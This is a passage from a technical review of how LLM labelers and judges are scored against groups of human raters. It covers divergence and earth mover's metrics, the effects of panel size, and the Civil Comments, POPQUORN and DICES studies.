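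For soft labels, the judge needs a distribution too. Guerdan and colleagues asked each model to rate every item ten times, with settings that let its answers vary, and counted the answers. One measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $H(x)$ for the share of humans who chose answer $x$ and $J(x)$ for the judge's share, it is

$$\text{KL} = \sum_x H(x)\ln\frac{H(x)}{J(x)}.$$

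The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and infinite if the judge never gives an answer that some human chose, which can easily happen with ten samples. Swapping $H$ and $J$ gives a different value. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and always finite. Unlike the earth mover's distance, neither divergence accounts for how far apart two answers are on a scale.

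The paper uses mean squared error for soft response sets. If a judge accepts "toxic" in 90% of its replies about the example comment and "not toxic" in 40%, the error for that comment is $(0.5-0.9)^2 + (0.8-0.4)^2 = 0.32$. These percentages can add up to more than 100% because a reply can accept both answers.

### When two scores rank judges differently

Suppose 60% of raters call a comment toxic. Judge Z answers "toxic" 95% of the time, and judge W does so 45% of the time. Z's most common answer matches the majority and W's doesn't, so Z has the better hit rate. But the KL divergence is 0.56 for Z and 0.05 for W, because W's mixture of answers is much closer to the raters' mixture.

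Guerdan and colleagues prove that if one score is not an increasing function of the other, the two scores give opposite rankings for some set of judges and human ratings. The proof builds a dataset from a single item on which the scores conflict, so it shows that a reversal is possible but not how often one would happen with real judges.

The theorem as stated is also slightly too strong. Cross-entropy, another of the paper's scores, equals

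$$-\sum_x H(x)\ln J(x) = \text{KL} + \Big(-\sum_x H(x)\ln H(x)\Big).$$

The bracketed term is the entropy of the human ratings. It is the same for every judge that rates the same items, so cross-entropy and KL divergence in this direction always rank judges identically. But neither score is an increasing function of the other across all possible human ratings. The proof works only if the two scores rank two judges differently against the same human ratings, which is a narrower condition than the theorem states.

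### The toxicity case study

The experiments cover 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models, all now old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Mistral models. For toxicity, Guerdan and colleagues used Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments rated "very toxic", "toxic" or "no/unsure".

The judges were compared by decision consistency, which is how often a judge's decision about whether a comment is toxic matches the raters' decision. The raters' decision is "toxic" if at least a chosen share of them would accept "toxic" as an answer. The judge's decision comes from applying the same rule to its repeated replies.

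Under the usual forced-choice method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh out of eight. Against the response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Sonnet's decision consistency was 30% worse. The published version by Guerdan and colleagues covers nine models, and the largest such loss across its experiments is 31%.

Nobody asked the human raters which answers they would accept, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed the response sets with a parameter, β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the toxicity task, if a share $s$ of raters chose "toxic" when forced to pick one answer, the share counted as accepting "toxic" is $s + \beta(1-s)$. With β at 0.3, a comment that 40% of raters called toxic becomes one that 58% would accept as toxic. If the cut-off is 50%, only 29% of raters need to have chosen "toxic"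 for the comment to count as toxic.

Which judge ranked highest depended on β, which the study assumed rather than measured. At β = 0, Sonnet had the highest decision consistency. Mistral Small overtook it once β reached 0.3, and in one analysis choosing Sonnet at that value reduced decision consistency by 34.5%.

The researchers defend 0.3 as plausible by measuring β in the judges, which did answer both kinds of question. It was 0.44 for Mistral Small and 0.32 for Sonnet, the two models closest to the human ratings, but only 0.11 for Mistral Large, 0.06 for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These values are good evidence that judges differ from each other, but much weaker evidence about people, since a model can give similar answers to people under forced choice and still accept a different range of answers.

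The choice of comments probably made a reversal more likely too. The sample contains comments with an "observed agreement level" between 0.2 and 0.5. This is presumably the share of raters who called the comment toxic, since the share who chose the most common of three options can't be below a third. If so, hardly any comments count as toxic at β = 0 and a 50% cut-off, but about 70% would count at β = 0.3 if the shares were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.5. A judge that rarely calls comments toxic would therefore score well at β = 0 and poorly at β = 0.3.

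The effect of β also fits this reading. Raising β from 0 to 0.05 lowers the required share of "toxic" answers only from 50% to 47%, but it doubled the estimated share of toxic comments. The case study fairly demonstrates how far a ranking can move on disputed comments, but the change would probably be smaller on a random sample of comments.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, ranking the judges by Cohen's kappa gave the same best judge as ranking them by the bias of their estimated prevalence. On another, rating the fluency of summaries, ranking by one version of KL divergence put GPT-3.5 Turbo first when Sonnet was best, which added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

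On average across all tasks, the judges chosen by squared error on response sets were better than those chosen by any forced-choice score. The comparison favoured squared error, because decision consistency also uses response sets. Among the forced-choice scores, KL divergence did best and stayed close to squared error until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The paper's main text and an appendix caption differ on which direction of KL works better, so the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence may be safer when only forced-choice ratings exist. Guerdan and colleagues recommend it for that reason in one of their analyses, but they criticise Elangovan and colleagues for relying on it, because it can't recover the missing response sets.

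### From ranking judges to ranking groups

Both studies compare judges against a fixed set of human raters, so they don't test which annotator group a model agrees with. The rating model in the paper by Guerdan and colleagues allows the raters to be a demographic group, such as women over 45, but the comparison is still between several judges and that one group. To find an alignment gap, a researcher has to compare one model against several groups.

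The basic argument carries over, since the example with groups A and B already contains a reversal between majority and individual agreement. Dividing individual agreement by its ceiling can also reverse the order of two groups, because each group has its own ceiling. This can't happen with two judges scored against one group, because both scores are divided by the same ceiling.

The same happens with cross-entropy and KL divergence. Suppose a model calls a comment toxic in 75% of its replies, while 60% of group A and 90% of group B call it toxic.

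| | Group A | Group B | Closer to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.05 | 0.07 | A |
| Cross-entropy | 0.73 | 0.40 | B |

Cross-entropy includes the group's own entropy, so group A gets a worse score because its members disagree with each other. A researcher can safely use either score to choose a judge, but the two scores can lead to opposite conclusions when used to compare groups.

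Forced choice could also create an alignment gap by itself. Suppose that in both groups, 20% of members accept only "toxic", 40% accept only "not toxic" and 40% accept either. If four fifths of those who accept either label choose "toxic" in group A, but only one fifth do in group B, then 52% of group A and 28% of group B answer "toxic". A model that answers "toxic" matches group A's majority but not group B's, and its agreement with individual members differs by 24 points between the groups, even though 60% of each group would accept the label.

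It is debatable whether this gap is an artefact. Some annotators may call doubtful comments toxic out of caution, and a moderator might well want to know that one group is more cautious than another. But a difference in caution is a separate finding from a disagreement about which comments are acceptable, and it would need a different remedy. A clear rule for doubtful comments might remove most of the gap.

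Guerdan and colleagues assume that the way people choose between acceptable answers doesn't depend on who is rating, and they acknowledge that this may be false in practice. Comparing groups would mean changing the paper's mathematics to estimate this behaviour separately for each group. In their simulations, about 100 ratings collected in both formats were nearly enough to match the results from full response sets. But the simulated raters followed one rule for every item within a task, so real groups would probably need more of these ratings.

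The 30% loss doesn't carry over to comparisons between groups either, because it describes a choice between judges under an assumed β, and neither study measured whether demographic groups differ in β. Sampling error is also a bigger problem when comparing groups. Two judges scored against the same panel are affected by the same unusual raters, so much of the error cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Two groups have separate panels, so an unusual set of raters in one can create a gap by itself.

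A first test would need only a few hundred comments. Researchers could show the same comments to members of two groups and ask each person for one answer, then for every answer they would accept. They could then score the same model labels against both kinds of answer. If the gap between the groups appeared only with the single answers, the groups would differ mainly in how they settle doubtful cases.

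## Comparing whole rating distributions: a study of 23 open-weight models

In a 2026 study, Occhipinti and colleagues compared the whole rating distribution of each of 23 open-weight models with that of each annotator group. This gives a model credit for reproducing a group's disagreements as well as its most common answer, whereas comparisons with majority labels or individual ratings use one answer at a time. Most of the models are newer than those in the studies of hate speech posts and POPQUORN comments.

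Scores that compare whole rating distributions depend on how widely a model spreads its probability over the scale. This spread can determine which group ranks first, even if the model's answers are unrelated to either group's views.

### The models and their rating distributions

The models come from five families (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3) and have between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. Eleven are base models, trained only to predict text. The other twelve are instruction-tuned, meaning their makers trained them further to follow requests. The study includes an instruction-tuned version of every base model.

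The models rated the POPQUORN comments for offensiveness, the POPQUORN emails for politeness and 1,992 tweets for intimacy, each on a five-point scale. Occhipinti and colleagues left out nonbinary raters and Hispanic or Latino raters because there were too few, so the results on race cover only White, Black and Asian raters.

Each prompt labels the five options A to E and ends where the answer's letter should go. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the researchers took the probabilities of the five letters and rescaled them to add up to 1. This gives a full rating distribution from a single run. Before rescaling, the five letters together had at least 96.7% of the probability in every model, so refusals and other replies were unlikely.

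A model's probabilities don't mean quite the same thing as a group's ratings, because a group's distribution describes differences between people. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) makes this point about repeatedly sampling a model's answer, which shows the randomness in one model's output. A match between the two distributions is therefore no evidence that a model represents the separate opinions within a group.

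### Earth mover's distance

The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, treats two rating distributions as piles of earth along the scale. It is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work means the share of probability moved times the number of scale steps it moves. With $P_k$ for the model's total probability on points 1 to $k$, $Q_k$ for the share of the group's ratings on those points and $K$ for the number of points on the scale, the distance is

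$$\text{EMD}=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|P_k-Q_k\right|.$$

Each term is the share of probability that has to move between point $k$ and the next point for the two distributions to match. If a model has 30% of its probability on points 1 and 2, and the group has 50% of its ratings there, then 20% has to move between points 2 and 3. The distance is the sum of these shares.

Occhipinti and colleagues turn the distance into a score on which higher is better:

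$$s = 1-\frac{\text{EMD}}{K-1}.$$

On a five-point scale, the largest possible distance is 4, which occurs when the model always answers 1 and every rater answers 5, or the reverse. The score is 0 at that distance and 1 when the distributions are identical.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, by contrast, ignore the order of the scale. With $p$ for the model's distribution, $q$ for the group's and $m=(p+q)/2$ for their average, Jensen–Shannon divergence is

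$$\text{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) uses the square root of this value as its main measure, partly because its range is fixed.

Suppose everyone in a group answers 1. A model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 5 have the same Jensen–Shannon divergence from the group, but their scores on $s$ are 0.75 and 0. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced this score for survey questions and gave a similar example.

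The two measures can also identify different groups as closer to the model. Suppose a model always answers 3. In group A, 40% of raters answer 3, 30% answer 2, and 30% answer 4. In group B, 60% answer 3, 20% answer 1, and 20% answer 5.

| | Group A | Group B | Closer to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score $s$ | 0.85 | 0.80 | A |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.27 | 0.16 | B |

More of group B chose the model's exact answer, but the rest of the group gave ratings further from it. Distance matters for a rating of offensiveness, so the earth mover's distance seems the better choice.

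The earth mover's distance is less suitable when the answers have no order. Merzlyakova and colleagues estimate that only about 40% of the answer sets in OpinionQA, the survey dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built, are clearly ordered, although the original study treated them all that way. Merzlyakova and colleagues therefore report both ordered and unordered distances. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on predicting disagreement that used the earth mover's distance for rating scales and the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each answer's share, for yes-or-no and other unordered labels.

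### How a model's spread can change the favoured group

Occhipinti and colleagues illustrate the case for whole distributions with a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

The groups have the same mean, so a score based on group means would show no difference between them. But the men all chose 2 or 3, while the women's ratings span the whole scale.

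Two hypothetical models each use one rating distribution for every comment. The even model puts 20% on each point, and the other puts 100% on 3. For the even model and the men, the crossings are 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, so the distance is 0.9 and the score is $1-0.9/4=0.775$. The other scores follow the same calculation. The last row uses the probabilities that Occhipinti and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 70B under default prompting.

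| Model | Men | Women | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all five points | 0.775 | 0.85 | Women |
| Everything on 3 | 0.875 | 0.625 | Men |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.64 | Men |

The favoured group differs between the two imagined models, although neither uses the comment or any information about gender. The even model does better with the women because their ratings cover more of the scale, while the concentrated model does better with the men because their ratings are all close to 3.

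Llama put 92% of its probability on ratings of 3 and 4, so it gives much the same result as the concentrated model. Its narrow distribution is enough to give men the better score on this comment, so the scores alone don't show that its ratings reflect a man's point of view.

Jensen–Shannon divergence produces the same reversal. The even model's divergence is 0.27 from the men and 0.17 from the women, while the concentrated model's is 0.22 from the men and 0.38 from the women. Kullback–Leibler divergence also puts the even model closer to the women, but it is infinite for the concentrated model with both groups.

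Whether this effect is an error depends on what the comparison is for. If women in general were split over the comment, the even model would better estimate how women's ratings are distributed, but it would still be useless for deciding which comments women find most offensive. With only four raters in each group, the difference in spread could easily be due to chance.

### The same problem in opinion surveys

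This effect had already caused a dispute about opinion surveys. Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 survey questions. The base models were closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's models with further training from human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. Two of OpenAI's models show the reversal for income:

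| Model | Income under \$30,000 | Income of \$100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-003 (further trained) | 0.692 | 0.708 |

Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the base models reflect the people who write on the internet, and noted that the groups closest to the further-trained models resemble the workers whose feedback OpenAI used. But text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, so the two models also differ in spread, like the two imagined ones.

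Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) replied in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey on topics such as income, education and health insurance. Many models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different answer orders to remove this bias, the base models gave nearly the same probability to every answer, whatever the question. Even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census results than to a uniform distribution on only six of the 25 questions.

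If a model's answers are spread almost evenly across the options, it will look closest to the group whose answers are spread most evenly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census questions and in the surveys that Santurkar and colleagues had used. The groups with the most evenly spread answers were people with low incomes among income groups, moderates among political groups, and Protestants and Catholics among religious groups. Widowed people had the least evenly spread answers among marital groups, as did people aged 65 or over among age groups. Santurkar and colleagues had found both to be poorly represented.

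This explanation is convincing for the base models. It also explains why models from different makers ranked the groups so similarly, since the ranking would depend mostly on the groups themselves. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found similar consistency in reward models, which score other models' replies during training. Each demographic group had about the same rank with every reward model. Shared training data could also produce this consistency, so it isn't enough to confirm the explanation.

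The explanation is less complete for concentrated models. A model that puts all its probability on one answer can score very well with a group whose members mostly agree, but only if it picks their answer. Text-davinci-003 represented widowed and older people poorly even though their answers were the least even, so its choice of answers must also have mattered. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found three exceptions, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, whose scores didn't follow the evenness of the groups' answers until the researchers averaged over answer orders.

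### Small panels favour narrow predictions

When a group has only one rater for a text, its rating distribution has no spread. We saw with the POPQUORN comments that small panels lower correlations and raise errors against group means. With the earth mover's distance, the penalty for a small panel depends on the spread of the model's distribution.

In *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013) asked whether a forecast that equals the true distribution always gets the best expected score against a limited sample. It doesn't when the score is the earth mover's distance. If the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and we observe one of them, the true distribution has an expected distance of 1/3 from that observation, while a forecast that puts everything on 0.5 has a lower expected distance of 1/4.

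The same thing happens with ratings. Suppose a whole group's ratings would split 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% across the five points of the scale. The table gives the expected scores of three models against random panels drawn from this group.

| Model's prediction | 1 rater | 2 raters | 3 raters | 6 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group's exact distribution | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 84% on 3 and 16% on 4 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
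| Everything on 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With one or two raters per text, a model that always answers 3 beats a model that reproduces the group perfectly. The expected score of the model that always answers 3 doesn't depend on panel size, because its distance from a panel is the average distance between 3 and each person's rating. Adding raters only makes that average vary less.

The distributions in the first two rows are about as spread out as those of the real models. Occhipinti and colleagues measured spread with the entropy formula that Brown and colleagues used for disagreement between raters, where 1 means an even distribution. The average was 0.92 for base models and 0.27 for instruction-tuned models, compared with 0.91 and 0.27 for the first two rows.

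If two groups had identical views but one had six raters per text and the other two, a typical base model could therefore show a gap of about 0.10, and a typical instruction-tuned model about 0.03. These figures depend on the assumed split.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show that Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't reward narrow predictions in this way, at least when the human ratings are the first distribution. That makes it safer for choosing between models scored against the same raters. But its scores still aren't comparable between groups with different panel sizes, because a model that reproduces the example group perfectly would have an expected divergence of 1.47 against one rater and zero against an unlimited panel.

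They also recommend a measure that takes account of order, the integrated quadratic distance. On a rating scale, it squares each crossing in the earth mover's formula before adding them up. With $P_k$ as before, $Q_k$ for the whole group's total and $\hat Q_k$ for the total in a panel of $n$ raters, the expected distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_k (P_k-\hat Q_k)^2=\sum_k (P_k-Q_k)^2+\frac1n\sum_k Q_k(1-Q_k).$$

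The last term is the noise from the small panel, and it doesn't depend on the model. A researcher can estimate it from any panel with at least two raters and subtract it, which would remove the penalty for small panels. The correction wouldn't help with the many texts that have a single Black or Asian rater.

### Results under default prompting

Averaged over the three tasks, the models in the 2026 study were closest to White raters and to raters with a college degree. The score for White raters was higher than the score for Black raters by 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. These gaps are equivalent to moving about 36% and 19% of the probability, respectively, by one point on the scale.

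Men and women had nearly the same scores, with average gaps below 0.01. The base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most of the instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest. Occhipinti and colleagues see this as a first sign that instruction tuning changes whose perspective a model reflects. They may be right, but a change in the spread of a model's ratings can also change which group it appears closer to, as it did for men and women in the imagined models.

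The panel size calculation fits the results on race quite well. In POPQUORN, White raters gave about six ratings per comment and Black raters gave fewer than two, so panel size alone could produce the whole gap for base models and more than half of it for instruction-tuned models.

The averages also hide differences between tasks. On politeness and intimacy, all twelve instruction-tuned models were closer to White raters than to Black raters, though on politeness half were closest to Asian raters. On offensiveness, only nine were closer to White raters than to Black raters, and the average gap was just 0.023. All twelve were closest to college graduates on politeness, but nine were closest to raters with a high school education or less on offensiveness. "White and college-educated" is therefore a poor description of how these models rate offensive comments.

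A gap of 0.023 corresponds to about 0.09 points on the five-point scale. On the same comments, Schäfer and colleagues found GPT-4o and Claude about 0.2 points further from individual Black raters than from individual White raters. The metrics are roughly comparable, because when a model's ratings are concentrated, its earth mover's distance from a group is nearly its average distance from the group's individual raters. The two studies used different models and different answer options. Unlike Schäfer's team, Occhipinti and colleagues gave the models the same end points as the human raters, which may have removed part of the gap.

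### Matched rater counts and the most likely option

Occhipinti and colleagues knew that spread could distort their scores, so they ran two checks.

In the first, they kept one random rating per group for each text, recomputed the scores and averaged the results over 20 draws. The gaps for base models shrank a lot, and a few changed sign. The researchers conclude that most of the base models' gaps came from the number of raters. The gaps for instruction-tuned models also shrank, but White raters stayed ahead in all of them, and the order for education reversed in only two.

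This is good evidence that the average White lead among instruction-tuned models isn't only a result of panel size. The twelve results aren't independent, though, because all the models are compared with the same small set of Black raters. The check also combines the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the much smaller lead on offensiveness would remain.

With one rating per group, the check also no longer compares whole distributions. The earth mover's distance to a single rating is the model's average absolute error, weighted by the probability it gives each possible rating. The check therefore supports a claim about distance to individual raters, much like the result by Schäfer and colleagues. A group whose members give more extreme ratings, or disagree more among themselves, will still tend to be further from a model that stays near the middle of the scale.

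The second check counts a match when the model's most likely option is also the group's most common rating, including ties, and ignores the model's spread. The gaps for base models largely closed. Instruction-tuned models still matched White raters more often in every case, and most of their race gaps were larger than before.

This check restores the advantage of larger panels, so the larger gaps are weaker support for the original finding than they seem. For the group that splits 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, a model whose most likely option is always 3 matches the most common rating on 40% of texts with one rater and on 69% of texts with six. Two groups with identical views could therefore show a gap of 29 percentage points. A model whose top choice is little better than random would gain much less from a larger panel, which may be one reason the base models' gaps closed.

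The first check removes the effect of panel size but keeps the model's spread, and the second does the opposite. A researcher could easily combine them by comparing the model's most likely option with one random rating from each group. This would measure individual agreement with equal panels and show whether the White lead remains when neither panel size nor the model's spread can affect it. Separate results for offensiveness would be especially useful, because the lead there is so small.

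### An average that hid a loss for Black raters

The study also tested whether prompting a model with a demographic profile, such as a race or gender, brings it closer to that group. The researchers compared the model's score for the group under this prompt with its score for the same group under default prompting.

Of the twelve instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse, with an average change close to zero. On offensiveness, however, a prompt to answer as a Black rater lowered the score against Black raters by 0.074, more than three times the White–Black gap of 0.023 on the same task. The corresponding prompts lowered the scores against Asian raters and against women by 0.035 each.

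The prompts mostly raised the models' offensiveness ratings, whether or not the group gave higher ratings than average. Black raters' mean rating was about 0.2 points above the average for all raters, but the prompt for Black raters raised the models' ratings by about 0.3 points. Women's mean was almost exactly the overall average, yet the prompt for women raised the ratings by about 0.16 points. Occhipinti and colleagues found that the more a prompt raised a model's ratings, the more the model's score fell.

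The losses don't seem to depend on one wording. When the researchers presented the profile as a short interview, with scripted answers giving the model's race or gender, the average effect on instruction-tuned models became more negative for every group.

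## Chatbot safety ratings in DICES: what small groups can show

In POPQUORN, a typical comment had only one or two Black raters, and all the ratings from Black raters came from about 32 people. In DICES, a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, every rater judged every conversation, so each conversation has more than one or two raters from each racial group. But these groups still have only 13 to 30 people each, which limits what any metric can show about them.

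### The conversations and the raters

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations. Most studies of groups use the smaller one, DICES-350, which has 350 conversations of up to five turns. In these, people tried to provoke LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, into saying something unsafe. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. A single "yes" makes the overall rating "unsafe". About 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

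The researchers wanted 120 raters from the United States, with 10 in each of 12 combinations of age and race. They recruited 123, then removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

| Group | Recruited | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 26 | 21 |
| Black | 29 | 23 |
| Latinx | 22 | 22 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 13 |
| White | 30 | 25 |
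| Women | 62 | 57 |
| Men | 61 | 47 |
| Generation Z | 56 | 49 |
| Millennials | 36 | 28 |
| Generation X or older | 31 | 27 |
| Everyone | 123 | 104 |

The filter removed 14 men but only five women, and none of the raters it removed were Latinx. Later studies differed in which raters they kept, so they don't all describe the same groups.

### GPT-4 and the typical rater

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, asked five models to rate the conversations from 1 ("completely safe") to 5 ("definitely unsafe"). They counted human "unsure" ratings as safe and kept 112 raters. They say they dropped 11 people who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time, several of whom had called nearly everything safe or everything unsafe. The 80% figure can't be right for the people who called everything safe, because the majority would have had to call more than 80% of conversations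 unsafe, and only about a third of all ratings were "unsafe". Filtering out people who disagree with the majority is also risky in a study of groups, because it could remove people with a real minority view.

GPT-4 did best when it analysed the conversation before rating it. Its ratings then correlated at 0.61 with the share of raters who called each conversation unsafe, or 0.59 after the researchers converted GPT-4's ratings to safe or unsafe. The median human rater's correlation with the average was 0.51, and GPT-4's 0.59 was higher than the correlations of about four fifths of individual raters. But the average of three random raters had a correlation of 0.72.

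When Movva and colleagues split the raters into random halves, the two halves' averages correlated at 0.95. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that implies a reliability of about 0.25 for a single rater. One rater should then correlate at about 0.50 with the average, and the mean of three at about 0.71, close to the observed values. GPT-4's 0.59 is the correlation expected from the mean of 1.6 raters, so GPT-4 matches the average better than a typical rater does, but less well than the mean of two raters.

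The high correlation between the halves also means that noisy human ratings don't explain most of GPT-4's remaining disagreements with the average. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most raters called unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice. For example, one user admitted to an affair and the chatbot recommended honest communication. About 77% of raters called this reply unsafe, while GPT-4 called it completely safe. GPT-4 was stricter on 21 other conversations, mostly ones in which the chatbot repeated a stereotype or didn't object to a hateful message.

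### Ten groups of about eleven people

Movva and colleagues then divided the raters by race and gender into ten groups of about 11 people each and correlated GPT-4's ratings with each group's mean rating.

They used a permutation test to judge these correlations. They shuffled the demographic labels among the raters 5,000 times, leaving each person's ratings intact, and recomputed the correlations each time. This gives the range of correlations we'd see for random groups of the same size. The groups must be the same size because having fewer raters lowers a correlation, whatever those raters think.

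*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same method because standard tests assume independent ratings, and ratings that share a rater or a conversation aren't independent.

All ten correlations fell within the 99% range for random groups, but the ranges were wide. For Latinx women, the range was 0.44 to 0.64, so GPT-4's correlation with them could have differed from a typical group's by nearly 0.10 without counting as unusual. In POPQUORN, the gap for Black raters that remained after accounting for panel size was 0.04 to 0.09, and a gap of that size could easily have gone unnoticed in DICES. Movva and colleagues concluded that the dataset is too small to settle whether GPT-4 agrees more with some groups, and they found the same problem with Llama and Gemini.

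DICES is still large enough to show that groups rate differently. Movva and colleagues report that earlier work on the dataset found White men more likely to call conversations safe. This is compatible with the null result for GPT-4, because a group's leniency has little effect on a correlation.

Movva and colleagues also argue that race and gender explain little of the variation in raters' agreement with GPT-4, because raters in the same group varied so much. The standard deviation of a rater's correlation with GPT-4 was 0.107 across all raters. Within groups, it ranged from 0.075 for Latinx women to 0.132 for Asian men. They point out that the within-group values should be lower than 0.107 if group membership predicted agreement.

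Differences between groups would make the spread within groups smaller than the overall spread, but only slightly. If the groups' true averages differed with a standard deviation of 0.03, the spread within groups would fall from 0.107 to 0.103. A standard deviation estimated from 11 people also has an error of about 0.02, so values between 0.075 and 0.132 are unsurprising even if every group has the same true spread. Individuals differ a lot in these figures, but modest differences between groups are still possible.

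### Why more conversations don't help

We know these 112 people's ratings exactly. But a claim that a model agrees less with Latinx people is about a much larger population, of which the raters are a small sample, and twenty other people from that population would have given a different average.

We can divide the resulting error into parts. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the model's label for conversation $i$ matches rater $j$'s, and 0 if it doesn't. Within a group,

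$$a_{ij} = \mu + r_j + c_i + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average agreement, $r_j$ is how much more often this rater matches the model than the average member does, $c_i$ is how much easier this conversation is to match, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. With $n$ raters and $m$ conversations, the variance of the group's observed average is

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}.$$

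Adding conversations reduces the last two terms but leaves the rater term unchanged.

When two groups rate the same conversations, a hard conversation usually lowers both groups' agreement, so much of the conversation term cancels in the comparison. Write $\sigma_d$ for how much the gap between the groups varies from one conversation to another. The squared standard error of the gap is then

$$\sigma_r^2\left(\frac1{n_A}+\frac1{n_B}\right)+\frac{\sigma_d^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{m}\left(\frac1{n_A}+\frac1{n_B}\right).$$

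If $\sigma_r$ is 0.10 and each group has 20 raters, the rater term alone gives a standard error of $0.10\sqrt{2/20} \approx 0.032$ and a 95% margin of about 0.06. The table also includes the other terms, with $\sigma_d$ at 0.15 and $\sigma_e$ at 0.40.

| Conversations | Margin, 20 raters per group | Margin, 80 raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| 350 | 0.065 | 0.035 |
| 3,500 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
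| Unlimited | 0.062 | 0.031 |

With 20 raters per group, going from 350 to 3,500 conversations would take 126,000 more ratings and reduce the margin by only 0.003. Recruiting 60 more raters per group for the same 350 conversations would take 42,000 more ratings and nearly halve the margin.

These standard deviations are assumptions, but 0.10 seems realistic for the raters. Movva and colleagues found a spread of 0.107, though for correlations rather than matches. Some of that spread is noise from the limited number of conversations, and removing it would leave roughly 0.095.

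An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.03 would require about 175 raters in each group, or nearly 900 across the five racial groups. DICES has 43,050 ratings, but it would need several times as many raters to detect gaps of this size that reliably.

### Resampling people as well as conversations

A bootstrap can include the rater term if it resamples raters. In each repetition, the researcher draws conversations with replacement, draws raters with replacement within each group, and keeps all the ratings the drawn raters gave to the drawn conversations. The researcher then recomputes the gap between the groups.

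Redrawing single ratings as if they were independent gives a much smaller margin. Twenty people who each rate 350 conversations produce 7,000 ratings. If the model matches about 70% of them, the margin for the gap between two such groups is about 0.015, less than a quarter of the 0.065 in the table. A gap of 0.03 would then look highly significant, even though a different 20 people could easily reverse it.

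Even when a bootstrap resamples raters, its intervals will tend to be too narrow for very small groups. DICES has seven raters whose education falls under "other", for example, and the bootstrap can only repeat those seven in different proportions.

### Many groups, and people who chose to take part

Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm when no group really differs. Movva and colleagues therefore used 99% ranges, which keep that chance to 10% or less. Prabhakaran and colleagues report their results both without a correction and with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. This method misses fewer real differences than a Bonferroni correction but allows more false alarms.

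DICES recruited raters by quota, so its groups are similar in size, and comparisons between races are more precise than in POPQUORN. But the quotas also mean that the average over all raters doesn't represent the country. Nearly half of the filtered pool belongs to Generation Z, for example. People who sign up for paid rating work may also differ from others of the same race and age, just as the unpaid volunteers on Lab in the Wild probably differ from people who'd never take an online test. No resampling method can correct for who agreed to take part. A bootstrap redraws from the same raters, so its interval doesn't include this error.

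### Replacing one human rating with a model's

Another way to evaluate an AI labeler is to test whether it could replace a human rater. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) puts the model's label into a panel of human ratings and checks whether the panel's agreement falls.

Their measure of agreement is Krippendorff's α, which is defined as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

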